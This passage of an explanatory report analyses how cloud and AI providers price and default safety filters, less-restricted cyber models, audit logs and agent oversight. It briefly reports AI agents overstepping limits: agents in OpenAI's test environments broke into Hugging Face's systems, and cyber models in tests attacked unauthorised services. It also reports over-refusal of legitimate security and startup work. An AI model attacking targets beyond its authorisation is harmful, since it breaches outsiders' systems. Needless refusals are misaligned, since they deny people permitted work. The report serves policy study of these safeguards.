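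That is less than a quarter of the $0.90 for AWS's two filters, and two-thirds of it pays for rereading the policy. The saving disappears if the policy is longer than about 5,900 tokens. With the larger version of gpt-oss-safeguard, the same checks cost $0.48, and the break-even length is about 2,400 tokens. The retailer would also have to write and test the policy and connect the model to its chatbot, most of which is unnecessary with AWS's own filters.

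Even the $0.21 is more than six times the chatbot's cost for Gemma 4 E2B. Part of the 28-fold gap therefore arises because a useful filter can take more computing power than a tiny chatbot. The rest could be profit, the cost of a more elaborate filter or a charge for convenience, but the price list alone doesn't show how much each contributes.

AWS doesn't seem to charge extra for a model because its purpose is safety. In its Sydney region, the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard has the same input price as the general-purpose gpt-oss model of the same size, and its output is a third cheaper. The larger versions of the two models cost the same. If safeguards were priced like razor blades, one might expect the safety models to cost more.

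### Whether filters could subsidise models

Filters can subsidise models only if the models lose money, and the evidence that they do is mixed. Anthropic published its accounts in October 2026, before a planned public share sale. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that the company took in $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and spent $5.6 billion on computing. Its operating profit for the first half of the year was 10% of revenue, excluding share-based pay and some other non-cash items. In the last quarter of 2025, however, it took in less than 70 cents for every dollar it spent on computing.

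Sacra reports that the ratio of Anthropic's revenue to its computing and infrastructure costs fell from 2.08 to 1.72 in the third quarter of 2026, mainly because Anthropic bought $5 billion of expensive short-term computing. Sacra warns that this ratio isn't a gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers), because the costs include more than answering customers' requests. Still, if revenue covers all the computing, it also covers the part that serves customers. Before the accounts came out, PitchBook (2026) had estimated Anthropic's gross margin at about 44%.

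A company can be profitable on average and still sell some models at a loss. PitchBook's later analysis, *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026), concludes that the lowest prices in the market are below the cost of serving the models. If so, this business does have loss leaders. But PitchBook says private lenders are funding the gap, and that funding can keep prices low without any profit on filters.

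OpenAI lost money in 2025. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, cites reported accounts that show revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion. Those costs are for the whole company, so they don't show that OpenAI sold tokens for less than it cost to produce them. Its moderation model can't be subsidizing token sales either, because it brings in no direct revenue and costs OpenAI money to run.

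For the large models, filters are too cheap to pay for much of a discount. Providers don't seem to publish their revenue from filters, but the price lists give an upper limit. For the chatbot on GPT-5.6 Sol, even if AWS's filters cost nothing to run and every such customer bought both, the $0.90 an hour could make up for a loss of at most 7% of the model's price. If 30% of customers bought them, the revenue could make up for about 2%.

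Filter sales could easily cover a loss on the smallest models. If 30% of customers bought both filters, AWS would collect an average of $0.27 an hour per chatbot, more than eight times the price of Gemma 4 E2B. But there is no clear sign that AWS sells small models at a loss. It charges $0.08, $0.29 and $0.38 per million output tokens for Google's Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. The smaller models are cheaper, as one would expect if prices roughly follow running costs.

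Competition also makes it hard to keep using filter sales to subsidize models. Google Cloud sells Model Armor for use with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others, on any cloud, so a retailer on Bedrock could replace a $0.45 content filter with a $0.04 one. LLM Gateway, a reseller, began charging $0.00001 per moderation request in August 2026 because handling requests isn't free, according to its *Moderations Pricing From August 7*. That would add about $0.02 an hour for the chatbot.

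AWS doesn't seem to have needed filter revenue to fund its models, since it cut the price of content checks by 80% in 2024. It would have to sell five times as many checks to bring in the same revenue. AWS may have expected that growth, its costs may have fallen, or it may have been responding to rivals. Whatever the reason, a low filter price makes it harder to subsidize models unless filter sales grow a great deal.

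Providers sometimes sell models cheaply to win customers. Google offered US government agencies a year of its Gemini for Government package for less than 50 cents per agency, after OpenAI and Anthropic had charged $1. Constellation Research's *Google Cloud's Gemini for Government ups the LLM price war* attributes such offers to competition for usage and market share. Google Cloud is also selling Gemini 3.8 Flash at half price until the end of 2026, and plans to make more money later by doubling the price of the model itself in January.

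A cloud company could still profit from other products that customers buy alongside a cheap model. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* includes cloud services and advertising among the ways that China's leading AI companies earn money indirectly from their models. AWS's price list gives a second example of a support chatbot, which handles 100,000 queries a month and searches 50 gigabytes of company documents using a service that costs $350 a month. If the queries and answers were as long as in the first example, the two filters would cost $90 a month and Gemma 4 E2B about $3. For this customer, document search would be a better candidate for the blade than the safety filters.

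## Which safeguards hosted models include by default

Several hosting services leave their paid filters off until a customer asks for them, which is consistent with the idea that charging separately for filters leads providers to leave them out. But the defaults at Microsoft and Google don't seem to fit that idea. Microsoft turns on a filter that it may charge for, and Google leaves off filters that appear to cost nothing.

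### What a customer gets without choosing

With the default settings, the retailer's chatbot gets no filter on Amazon Bedrock. Even if the retailer has set up a guardrail, AWS applies it only when the retailer's software refers to it in a call to the model.

A retailer that does set up a guardrail may still miss the better version. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces tiers for content filters and denied topics* (2025) describes a Standard tier that is better at catching misspelled versions of harmful text and works in up to 60 languages. To use it, customers must agree to let AWS process their text in more than one region. Some firms have to keep their data in one place, so the Standard tier is probably off by default more because of privacy than price.

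Microsoft's Foundry applies a filter by default. According to Microsoft's *Guardrails & controls for Models sold by Azure (classic)*, the filter blocks text it rates as medium or high in severity. For example, it blocks insults aimed at a particular group, which it rates as medium, but allows stereotypes, which it rates as low.

The retailer might have to pay for this filter. Unlike AWS, Microsoft also charges for the model when the filter blocks a prompt.

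Microsoft gives conflicting instructions for turning the filter off. It describes a simple switch for some models in the older version of the portal, but its access rules and its guide to the new portal require approval. Some customers of the older version may also have no filter without realising it, because Microsoft doesn't apply one if they reach certain models through a different programming interface.

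Microsoft's guide to the new portal also seems to mix up the filter labels. It calls the "low" setting the least restrictive, although that setting blocks everything of low severity and above. A retailer that followed the labels to get the strictest filter would get the loosest.

Developers using Google's Gemini models can adjust filters for harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content and dangerous content, but these are off by default. Google's *Safety settings* gives the reason as "the model's inherent safety". Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* lists the same default for Gemini 2.5 Flash and all later models, which suggests that Google used to have the filters on by default.

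Some of Gemini's protections cannot be turned off. Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* lists child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons among the severe harms that the models always guard against.

Alibaba Cloud sells its guardrails as a separate product. Activating the product is free, but doing so turns on a paid check for harmful content. The checks for sensitive content and for attacks on the model stay off until the customer enables them, and each costs extra, according to Alibaba Cloud's *Activation and billing overview*.

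Cloudflare, which carries internet traffic for many websites, offers a gateway that sits between a deployer's software and the models it uses. The gateway can check messages with Llama Guard, Meta's open-weight filter model. Cloudflare's *Usage considerations* explains that customers have to enable these checks and pay for the computing the checks use.

OpenAI and Anthropic don't charge separately for trained refusals or misuse monitoring. OpenAI also runs extra screening on cybersecurity requests. Its *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes this screening as a way to prevent misuse.

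| Price and default | Safeguards | What a customer can change |
|---|---|---|
| Built in and not for sale | Trained refusals in OpenAI's and Anthropic's models; Gemini's protections against severe harms | No setting turns them off |
| Free and on | Misuse monitoring by OpenAI and Anthropic; OpenAI's cybersecurity screening | Some customers qualify for less |
| Paid and on | Microsoft's default filter, if Microsoft bills for it; Alibaba Cloud's check for harmful content, after activation | Microsoft's customers can adjust the filter but generally need approval to turn it off; Alibaba Cloud's choose whether to activate the product |
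| Free and off | Gemini's adjustable filters; OpenAI's moderation model | Any customer can use them |
| Paid and off | Amazon Bedrock's filters; Cloudflare's filters; Alibaba Cloud's checks for sensitive content and attacks | Any customer can turn them on and pay |

Microsoft's filter is the clearest exception to the simple prediction that providers leave out safeguards they can sell. It is on by default, and most customers can't easily turn it off. If Microsoft charges for it, this default is what one would expect from a provider that wanted to earn money from its filters. If Microsoft doesn't charge, it is including a service that it also sells separately.

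Google's adjustable filters are an exception in the other direction, because they are free but off by default. Leaving them off would be a poor way to sell Model Armor, Google's separate paid filter, because customers who want a filter can turn on the free ones by changing a setting.

These exceptions show that charging separately for a safeguard doesn't determine whether it is on by default, though it may still influence that choice. AWS, Cloudflare and Alibaba Cloud all have paid filters that are off by default, as predicted.

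Microsoft also has a filter for copied code that protects Microsoft itself. The company promises to defend its customers against some copyright claims over what its models write, but customers may have to use this filter to qualify, according to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*. Microsoft would bear some of the cost of this harm, and it includes the filter by default, much as the provider with a hundred customers did once it had to pay for harm to outsiders.

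However, a filter that is turned on doesn't always run. If Microsoft's filter is down or takes too long, the request goes through unfiltered, and the deployer has to check for an error message to know this happened. Cloudflare also lets the request through if the customer has chosen only to flag categories, but stops it if the customer has chosen to block any category.

### Other reasons to leave a filter off

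Most messages to a retailer's chatbot are harmless, but filters sometimes block them. Suppose that one in 1,000 messages is harmful, and that a filter catches 90% of the harmful ones but also blocks 1% of the rest. At 1,000 messages an hour, it would block about ten harmless customer messages and an average of 0.9 harmful ones each hour. The retailer might reasonably decide not to use the filter, even if it were free.

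Some deployers have much more trouble with safeguards because their normal work involves sensitive subjects. Bell's *Azure OpenAI API* (2026), a post on Microsoft's support forum, describes a startup that had loosened its filters as far as it could. Microsoft's filter still blocked one of its prompts, even after the startup removed anything that might look suspicious. This is only one customer's account, but Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports similar trouble among security researchers, many of whom have seen high refusal rates across the leading models.

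Filters also slow responses. Cloudflare estimates that its checks typically add about half a second to a request, and more to a long one. A shopper asking about a delivery might not notice, but an agent that called a model 40 times to complete a task would take 20 seconds longer if each call were delayed by that much.

The delay can be more noticeable if the chatbot normally shows its answer as the model writes it. Cloudflare can't yet filter such answers properly. Depending on how the deployer connects, it either holds back the whole answer until it has checked it, or shows the answer unfiltered and only records what the filter would have flagged. At 100 tokens a second, a 375-token answer takes almost four seconds to finish, and with the first method the shopper sees nothing until then.

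A deployer may also already have a filter. If the retailer used Cloudflare's guardrails with a model on Foundry, two filters would check every message, and the retailer might pay for both. Leaving the host's filter off by default avoids this duplication for customers who bring their own, but it leaves everyone else without one.

Google gives a similar reason, that the model's training makes a filter unnecessary for most uses. But Google also warns app developers that its models can still produce harmful responses, especially when someone explicitly asks for them. The argument is therefore stronger for a retailer worried about accidental rudeness than for one worried about users who deliberately seek harmful responses.

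Different products also need different rules. Google gives the example of video game dialogue, where a developer may want to allow more dangerous-sounding content. This is a good reason to make filters adjustable, but it doesn't explain why they should be off by default, since Microsoft lets customers adjust a filter that is on by default.

Customers may also object when a paid filter adds a charge they didn't ask for, like the Azure customer who turned off safety evaluation. Alibaba Cloud seems to have anticipated this when it began charging for its prompt-attack detector, as it told customers to disable the detector if they didn't need it and wanted to avoid the fee. The fee gave customers a reason to remove a safeguard they already had.

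Most of these reasons apply to free filters as much as paid ones. They can explain why Google leaves its filters off by default, which a wish to sell filters can't easily explain. They could explain AWS's default just as well, so AWS charging for its filters is only weak evidence that it leaves them off to make money.

The default matters more when fewer deployers change it, but there doesn't seem to be any published evidence on how many do so for AI filters. None of these companies appears to report what share of its customers turn a filter on, loosen it or ask to remove it. The complaints on Microsoft's forum don't show how common such changes are, because they come from people who tried to change their settings. Satisfied customers and those who never looked at the settings have little reason to post there.

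If nearly every deployer chose its filters carefully, it would matter little that Microsoft turns them on by default and AWS leaves them off. But if most deployers never checked the settings, their users would have a filter only when the provider had turned it on by default. Microsoft and AWS could probably tell from their own records which case is closer to the truth.

### Paying for fewer restrictions

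GPT-5.6 Cyber, the most expensive OpenAI model on Bedrock, refuses fewer requests. AWS lists it at $13.75 per million input tokens and $82.50 per million output tokens, 2.5 times the price of GPT-5.6 Sol. At first sight, OpenAI seems to be charging customers to remove its safeguards, the opposite of selling them as extras.

GPT-5.6 Cyber is a version of Sol that OpenAI trained further for security research. OpenAI wanted it to be better at tasks such as finding unknown flaws in software, and to refuse fewer requests that could help either an attacker or a defender. Customers need OpenAI's approval to use it.

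They get it through Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for people who defend computer systems. Daybreak has two levels of access. Daybreak Blue gives approved customers the ordinary Sol model without the extra screening of cybersecurity requests, and Daybreak Red gives them GPT-5.6 Cyber.

OpenAI tested how often each version would carry out advanced requests, such as getting around a login or developing an exploit, a method of attack that uses a software flaw.

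| Version | Advanced requests completed | Price on Bedrock per million tokens (input / output) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.5% | $5.50 / $33 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol through Daybreak Blue | 2.0% | $5.50 / $33 |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber through Daybreak Red | 95.0% | $13.75 / $82.50 |

Removing the screening costs nothing extra, but it made little difference on this test because Sol's trained refusals remained. Removing it may matter more for everyday defensive work, which the test didn't cover. Customers pay the higher price only when they switch to a differently trained model, which is the closest example so far of a provider putting a price on trained refusals.

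The gap was even wider on OpenAI's own platform for a while. In September 2026, OpenAI charged $12.50 for input and $75 for output on GPT-5.6 Cyber but sold Sol at a promotional price of $4 and $20, so Cyber cost 3.1 times as much for input and 3.75 times as much for output. AWS matches OpenAI's rate for keeping data in a chosen region, which includes the 10% surcharge. This implies that Sol normally costs $5 and $30 on OpenAI's platform, which gives the same ratio of 2.5. Cyber also tends to reason at greater length than Sol, so customers' bills could differ by more than the prices per token.

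OpenAI doesn't explain why Cyber costs more. The cost of vetting customers doesn't explain it well, because Daybreak Blue customers also need approval and pay the same as everyone else. Cyber also isn't simply a better model. It beat Sol at turning known flaws into working exploits, but did worse on OpenAI's test of finding and reporting flaws. On a harder exploit test, Sol did best under the standard limits.

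There are at least two plausible reasons for the higher price. OpenAI may be recovering the cost of the extra training from a small group of customers, or it may be charging security firms more because they are willing to pay more, which would be a form of versioning. For a security firm, the ordinary Sol model is a bit like the Sharp DVD player with the covered button, since it may have much of the ability the firm wants but refuses requests that call for it. OpenAI sells the specialised skills and the lower refusal rate together, so we can't tell from the price how much customers pay for each.

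If providers can charge more for models that refuse less, they might be tempted to make their ordinary models refuse too much. According to Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, OpenAI sees cybersecurity as an important way to increase its sales to businesses, and the research firm Gartner expects worldwide spending on AI cybersecurity to nearly double to $51.3 billion this year.

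But OpenAI also gives up revenue by limiting who can buy these models, and its *Daybreak* advertises $1 billion in credits for defenders. Credits can attract customers who will pay later, so they don't prove that OpenAI is being generous. Still, a company that mainly wanted to charge for fewer refusals would probably not give Daybreak Blue customers relaxed screening at the ordinary price.

Other developers have similar programmes. Shao reports that Google offers vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without cybersecurity guardrails, and that Anthropic gives vetted users access to abilities that its public models might block. Anthropic has since reorganised its programme into three levels of access (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*).

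OpenAI's Daybreak customers get fewer refusals but accept other safeguards, so OpenAI in effect relies less on the model to refuse and more on knowing who is using it. It checks customers' identity, monitors their use and restricts what they may use the models for. Since September 2026, it has also required individual users to have a hardware security key, a physical device that makes it harder for someone else to take over their account.

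GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI released in November 2026, also has a safeguard inside the model. OpenAI trained it to attack only targets that a researcher has authorised. OpenAI tested this by giving the model a difficult assignment in an environment that also contained easily hacked services it wasn't supposed to touch. Without any safety instructions, the model attacked one of those services in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6 Cyber, Riley reports. OpenAI saw no violations when the model had the instructions. The test drew on an incident in July, when AI agents in OpenAI's test environments broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while working on a task.

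Microsoft doesn't list a fee for relaxing its filters, but some customers can get the option more easily than others. Bell's startup applied to turn its filters down further, and Microsoft refused because the startup was "unmanaged", meaning it had no Microsoft account team. The startup couldn't apply for one because Microsoft wasn't accepting applications.

This rule is defensible, since Microsoft knows more about customers it works with closely and may find it easier to hold them responsible. But it can make a customer's relationship with Microsoft matter more than its need. A startup with the need but no close relationship could move to Bedrock, where no filter is on by default. A provider with strict defaults may therefore lose customers to less strict rivals.

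### The Grok paywall

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, tried a simpler restriction in January 2026. Users of the social network X had been asking xAI's chatbot, Grok, to edit photographs of real women, and in some cases children, so that they appeared in bikinis or nearly naked. On 9 January, Grok began telling people on X that only paying subscribers could generate and edit images. Those who didn't pay could still use the image features in the separate Grok app and on its website.

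The British prime minister's office objected that the restriction merely turned the creation of unlawful images into a premium service. X later defended it, saying it would help hold abusers accountable. That argument has some merit, because subscribers must provide payment details and a price deters some people who would misuse a free tool. But a subscription doesn't show what someone intends to do with the feature. Grok's users only had to pay, whereas OpenAI asks Daybreak customers to show that their work is authorised.

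The paywall also did not protect women from harassers who subscribed. On 14 January, X announced that it was blocking Grok on X from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing, including for paying subscribers.

This case is nearly the reverse of razor-and-blades pricing. X charged for the risky feature and at first left the safeguard out for paying users. After a few days of public anger, it announced a safeguard for both paying and non-paying users.

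### Why some safeguards stay in every tier

Scammers and others who want to misuse a model won't pay extra for a safeguard that stops them. They will choose a version without it if the provider offers one. A safeguard against deliberate misuse therefore works only if every version of the model has it, or if the provider checks who gets the version without it.

By contrast, a provider can sell filters against accidental harm as options without defeating their purpose. If one retailer buys a filter that stops its chatbot from insulting shoppers, its shoppers benefit whether or not other retailers buy one.

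Google's settings roughly follow this division. Its protections against child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons are always on, while developers can choose how much harassment or sexually explicit content to allow. The division isn't perfect, since people can also use a chatbot to write harassing messages on purpose.

Providers also have reputations to protect. In the example of the hundred customers, the provider earned 170 more by selling the safeguard separately than by including it for everyone. Suppose a scandal would cost it 1,000, which is two and a half times its profit on the model. It would then do better to include the safeguard if this reduced the chance of a scandal by more than 17 percentage points. If a scandal would cost 10,000, the threshold would be 1.7 points.

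A provider that cares only about profit may therefore include safeguards against rare but very serious harms while charging for protection against milder ones. It may even delay a product. Axios reports that in August 2026, OpenAI said it was holding back its Astra model, which had reached a critical level of hacking ability in safety tests. OpenAI released it in September.

Reputation works less well when nobody can tell which model caused the harm. Grok's images appeared publicly in replies from its own account, so people could tell who was responsible. The victim of a scam email will probably never find out which model wrote it, let alone which company hosted the model. Microsoft's harmful content categories don't include fraud, so even its default filter might let through a polite and convincing scam.

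## Monitoring, logs and administrative controls in higher-priced plans

Finding out which software caused a harm usually requires a record of what the software did, and many firms include detailed records only in their more expensive plans. The closest precedent for AI comes from email. In May and June 2023, hackers with apparent links to the Chinese government, whom Microsoft calls Storm-0558, broke into email accounts that Microsoft hosted for 22 organisations. The US State Department detected the breach because it had paid extra for a log.

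### The log that caught Storm-0558

The fullest account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The board brought together government and private experts to investigate major U.S. cyber incidents.

When someone signs in to Microsoft's web mail, Microsoft issues a token, a piece of data that proves who they are, and signs it with a secret key. The hackers had a key that Microsoft had created in 2016 for consumer accounts. A flaw in Microsoft's software meant that tokens signed with that key also opened business and government accounts, so the hackers could get into almost any mailbox on the service. They downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone and also got into the accounts of the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to China.

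The State Department, rather than Microsoft, noticed the intrusion on 15 and 16 June, largely because of an alert that its security staff had written and nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi". The alert relied on MailItemsAccessed, a log that tracks access to mailboxes. Microsoft supplied this log only with a premium auditing product, which the State Department had through its G5 licence. Few, if any, of the other victims had the log.

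The State Department told Microsoft, which then found the 21 other organisations. One customer's purchase of the log therefore helped 21 others, most or all of which hadn't paid for it.

The Commerce Department was one of them. Microsoft told it on 23 June that the hackers had taken data on 21 June, but later records showed that they had first got in on 6 June. Microsoft switched on the premium log for the department, but it had never collected the earlier data because the department didn't have the right licence. In Britain, the National Cyber Security Centre had trouble checking Microsoft's account of earlier activity because the British victims didn't have the premium logs either.

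How long a firm keeps its logs also matters. Microsoft published 15 May as the start date of the intrusion, but that date depended on logs that firms typically keep for 30 days, so the intrusion may have begun earlier. According to an analyst at Directions on Microsoft (2023), which follows the company's products, Microsoft later told customers to check their logs as far back as April 2021. By then, customers on the cheaper E3 plan could look back only to June 2023, and those on the E5 plan to September 2022.

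Buying the log wasn't enough. The State Department had been looking for odd activity in its mailboxes for three years, and it investigated an alert that had sometimes been false before. The Cyber Safety Review Board heard that few organisations studied this log in detail, and that smaller ones would struggle to.

### What Microsoft made free

The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It wrote that "this course of business should stop," referring to the practice of selling detailed security logs as part of a paid package. It recommended that cloud firms log all access to customers' business data, keep the logs for at least six months and give customers access at no extra charge.

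Microsoft had already changed course by then. In July 2023, it promised in *Expanding cloud logging to give customers deeper security visibility* to give ordinary customers detailed logs of email access and more than 30 other types of log data that had previously required the premium product. It also promised to keep their logs for 180 days instead of 90.

MailItemsAccessed, the most important log, was slow to reach ordinary customers. In October 2023, Redmondmag's *Microsoft Purview Audit Standard Perks May Not Arrive Until 2024* (2023) reported that they might not get it until September 2024. They got a preview version in May 2024. In *Increased security visibility through new Standard Logs in Microsoft Purview Audit*, a Microsoft employee posting as arishojaswi (2024) told administrators to run a command for every user on a standard licence to make sure the new logs reached the audit system.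 Customers that missed this instruction could have had no records from a log that was available to them for free.

Federal agencies got the logs more easily. After a six-month trial with some agencies, Microsoft gave the logs to all those that used its auditing product, and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, said that Microsoft would switch them on automatically. In January 2025, CISA (2025) published a guide to using the logs.

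That same month, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed every member of the Cyber Safety Review Board, according to Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025). The members who had told cloud firms to stop charging for logs were therefore no longer on the board to check whether the firms had stopped. The board's future was still unsettled in September, when Greene (2025), in *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?*, argued for keeping and improving it.

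Microsoft now keeps ordinary customers' audit records for 180 days. It keeps premium customers' records of email, files and sign-ins for a year, or for ten years with an additional licence. Premium customers also get extra details, such as the sensitivity label on an email that someone opened.

### A seller that profits from its own weak spots

Both the stolen key and the flaw were Microsoft's responsibility, and no customer could have fixed either. Customers could only watch for signs of a break-in, and they had to pay Microsoft for the log they needed to do so. The log was worth more when the email service was less secure, so a seller in this position has at least some reason to be slow about fixing its product.

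There is little evidence that Microsoft neglected security in order to sell logs. The board traced the failure to more ordinary causes. Microsoft used to replace its consumer keys by hand, stopped in 2021 after the process contributed to a major outage, and hadn't yet built a system to replace them automatically. It also lacked the records to work out how the hackers had stolen the key, which counts against the sales explanation because a company with that motive would still have wanted good logs for itself.

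MailItemsAccessed has also helped detect other government-backed break-ins, so Microsoft could have sold it even without this flaw. Any profit from the log was probably much smaller than the damage the intrusion did to Microsoft's reputation, although neither figure seems to be public.

It is unclear whether the intrusion prompted the change. When Microsoft announced the free logs, Jen Easterly, then the head of CISA, said that the agency and Microsoft had been working on the matter for over a year. The talks therefore began well before the intrusion, and Microsoft may have been planning the change anyway. But after more than a year of talks the log was still not free, and Microsoft announced the change within weeks of the State Department's discovery.

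The case is better evidence of the pricing's effects than of the motive behind it. CISA concluded from its own tests that the hackers couldn't have avoided leaving traces in MailItemsAccessed, so every victim with that log would have had them. Victims without it mostly had to rely on what Microsoft could tell them. The pricing looks more like versioning than razor-and-blades, because nothing in the board's account suggests that Microsoft sold email at a loss and recovered the money by charging for logs.

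### What AI companies put in their higher plans

OpenAI and Anthropic now divide their business plans in much the same way. Both include single sign-on in their cheaper team plans. This lets employees use their normal work login, so a firm can cut off access when someone leaves. The enterprise plans add detailed logs and SCIM, which automatically creates and removes accounts.

| Feature | OpenAI | Anthropic |
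|---|---|---|
| Single sign-on | Business and Enterprise | Team and Enterprise |
| Automatic account management | Enterprise | Enterprise |
| Logs for audits and investigations | Enterprise and Edu | Enterprise |
| Special data-retention terms | Contracted plans | Enterprise |
| Agents | Business and Enterprise | Team and Enterprise (Claude Code, a programming agent) |

OpenAI charges $20 a month per standard seat for ChatGPT Business with annual billing, or $25 with monthly billing, and aims the plan at teams of 2 to 200 employees. Firms that want the Enterprise plan have to contact its sales team. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business overview* also directs customers who want OpenAI to keep none of their data to a contracted plan.

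Anthropic lets customers buy its Enterprise plan online. According to *Claude Team vs Enterprise* (2026), a standard seat cost $20 a month on both the Team and Enterprise plans in May 2026, but Enterprise customers also paid for all their usage. Tactiq, which sells AI tools for meetings, puts the Enterprise minimum at 20 seats. If that is right, a firm with five employees would pay $100 a month for Team and at least $400 for Enterprise, before any usage. The minimum could put off a small firm more than the price per seat does.

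Even on the Enterprise plan, a customer may need to buy other software to make use of the logs. OpenAI's *Compliance API documentation* explains how to connect them to tools from companies such as Microsoft and Palo Alto Networks. Some of these tools provide data loss prevention, which means checking for confidential information leaving the firm. OpenAI keeps the logs for only 30 days, so a customer that wants to keep them longer has to download them regularly.

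Google includes its Model Armor filter in the Gemini Enterprise subscription, while Microsoft sells oversight of agents as a separate product. Agent 365, on sale since 1 May 2026, helps a company track its AI agents, set rules for them and secure them. It costs $15 per user per month. Microsoft's E5 and Copilot subscriptions don't include it, according to Redress Compliance's *Microsoft Agent 365 licensing guide*.

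Agent 365 does come with Microsoft 365 E7, a new $99 plan. *M365 E7 to Launch May 1 for $99 Per User Per Month* (Foley, 2026) describes the plan as combining E5, Copilot, Agent 365 and a set of identity and network controls. Directions on Microsoft (2026) calculates that the bundle costs $15 a month less than its parts. Agent 365 also costs $15 a month, so a customer that wanted everything else in the bundle would in effect get the oversight tool free.

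Charging per user has a safety advantage because adding another agent doesn't make oversight more expensive. A firm with 100 licensed users pays $18,000 a year for Agent 365 however many agents it runs. By contrast, the cost of Bedrock's content filters rises with every message. The agents themselves can cost far more than Agent 365. Redress Compliance, which advises companies on software contracts, says a single agent running every night can use more than $180,000 of Microsoft's credits in a year.

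### Whom these controls protect

Most of these features mainly protect the firm that pays for them. A firm without single sign-on may lose its sales plans to a former employee, but it bears that loss itself and can decide whether the protection is worth the price. If it decides badly, or the price is too high, that is a problem for the firm and its supplier rather than an external harm.

The distinction is less clear in practice because firms hold information about other people. The former employee might also take customers' medical records. A control that a firm buys to protect itself can therefore protect outsiders too, and the firm may buy too little of it if it ignores their losses.

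Logs are the hardest to classify. A firm would pay for a log that helps it catch a dishonest employee or satisfy an auditor. But someone harmed by the firm's AI agent might need the same log to prove what happened. Because the log would then be evidence against the firm, the firm might prefer not to have it even if it were free, much as it might not want a filter that annoys its customers.

Settings that limit how long a provider keeps data raise the same problem. A law firm has good reasons to want its conversations deleted quickly, but investigators cannot read them after they are deleted.

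Human approval may be the control on agents that protects outsiders most directly. According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026), agents on its Enterprise and Edu plans need approval by default before writing to other software, though the agent's builder can change this. OpenAI doesn't sell this check as an extra, and it doesn't charge for misuse monitoring either.

The higher-priced plans mostly fit the theory of versioning and are weaker evidence that providers make customers pay extra to protect the public. Logs are the main exception, because outsiders may need them and the cheaper plans leave them out.

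### The case for charging more

Large customers have different needs from small ones. A firm with 5,000 employees may need software to remove the accounts of people who leave, while the owner of a firm with five can do it by hand. Microsoft similarly said, when it expanded its free logs, that customers differ in where they store logs, how they analyse them and how long they keep them.

Logs also cost money to handle. Microsoft warned federal agencies that the newly free logs could increase the data entering their security systems by up to ten times, and told them to plan for the expense. A customer that never looks at its logs would waste most of that money.

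Redress Compliance found that 5% to 20% of its clients' employees needed premium auditing. Clients that bought it only for those employees spent 40% to 70% less than if they had upgraded everyone to E5 to get it. The consultancy is paid to help customers spend less, but it also reports that in the incidents it reviewed, the 180 days of standard logs almost always covered the period investigators needed.

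A firm that buys logs for only some employees may have none for the accounts attackers choose to break into. Before Microsoft changed its policy, a firm that bought premium auditing for a tenth of its staff would have had no MailItemsAccessed records for the rest.

Payments from large customers may also fund tools that everyone later gets. The MailItemsAccessed log began as a premium feature, and the State Department's use of it helped show its value. If Microsoft had expected to give the log away from the start, it might have built the log later or not at all. This argument is plausible but hard to test, since Microsoft could also have paid for the log out of its ordinary email revenue.

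The argument also doesn't depend on providers charging for basic records. Microsoft still sells premium auditing more than three years after it announced the free logs. It now charges for longer storage, faster access and extra detail, which cost more to provide or matter mainly to large firms.

### Records for small firms that use agents

Suppose a five-person accounting firm on ChatGPT Business has an agent that sends documents to clients, and the agent emails one client's tax return to another client. An investigator would want to know what instructions the agent had that day, what it had stored in its memory and what commands it had sent to the email system.

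OpenAI's Enterprise logs record an agent's configuration and every change to it, a trace of each run, the agent's requests to other software, and each time it reads, writes or deletes something in its memory. The Business plan includes agents, but OpenAI offers the platform that provides these logs only to Enterprise and Edu customers. Similarly, Anthropic includes Claude Code in its Team plan but offers audit logs only in Enterprise.

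The accounting firm would still have the email itself and whatever its email provider had recorded. It might also have the conversation in which an employee set the agent its task, and OpenAI might have internal records. But these might not show whether the agent had misread a clear instruction or an employee had given it a bad one. That would matter to the client whose tax return was misdirected, and who had no say in which plan the firm bought.

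A small firm that builds its own agent is in a better position, because its software handles every message and can save a copy. The retailer's chatbot from the earlier examples produces about 1.7 million characters an hour, or roughly 7 gigabytes in 180 days, which would fit on a cheap memory stick. But AWS leaves its logs off by default, so the retailer would have to think of saving the messages. It would also be storing its shoppers' personal details, which is a fair reason not to save everything automatically.

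Large firms can lose records too. The State Department's alert came 32 days after the date Microsoft gave for the start of the intrusion. If an attack on an OpenAI Enterprise customer went unnoticed for as long, and the customer hadn't been downloading its logs, the records of the first two days would already be gone.

There seem to be no published figures on how often missing logs have delayed investigations into AI agents. Agents at small firms may mostly make mistakes that are easy to spot and cheap to fix. But more small firms will probably let agents send emails, change records and spend money, and then missing logs will matter more.

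Few of these firms could do what the State Department did, since they have no security team to write alerts or check them. But an investigator can still learn from a log that nobody looked at when it was made, so a small firm would probably gain more from a basic log that is on by default than from the dashboards and analysis tools in the higher-priced plans.

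## Who has reason to pay for safety between model provider and deployer

Deployers can also do safety work, though in the example of the hundred customers the provider alone decided who would have a safeguard. A retailer can test its chatbot, train the model further on examples of bad answers, or add another company's filter. The more the provider does, the less the retailer has to do, so each firm would like the other to pay.

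Two recent papers use game theory to work out how much the provider and the deployer would each do for safety. In both, the provider may do less than would be best for the firms together. A government rule requiring deployers to reach a minimum level of safety can make the final product less safe in one paper but not in the other.

### Deployers that compete with each other

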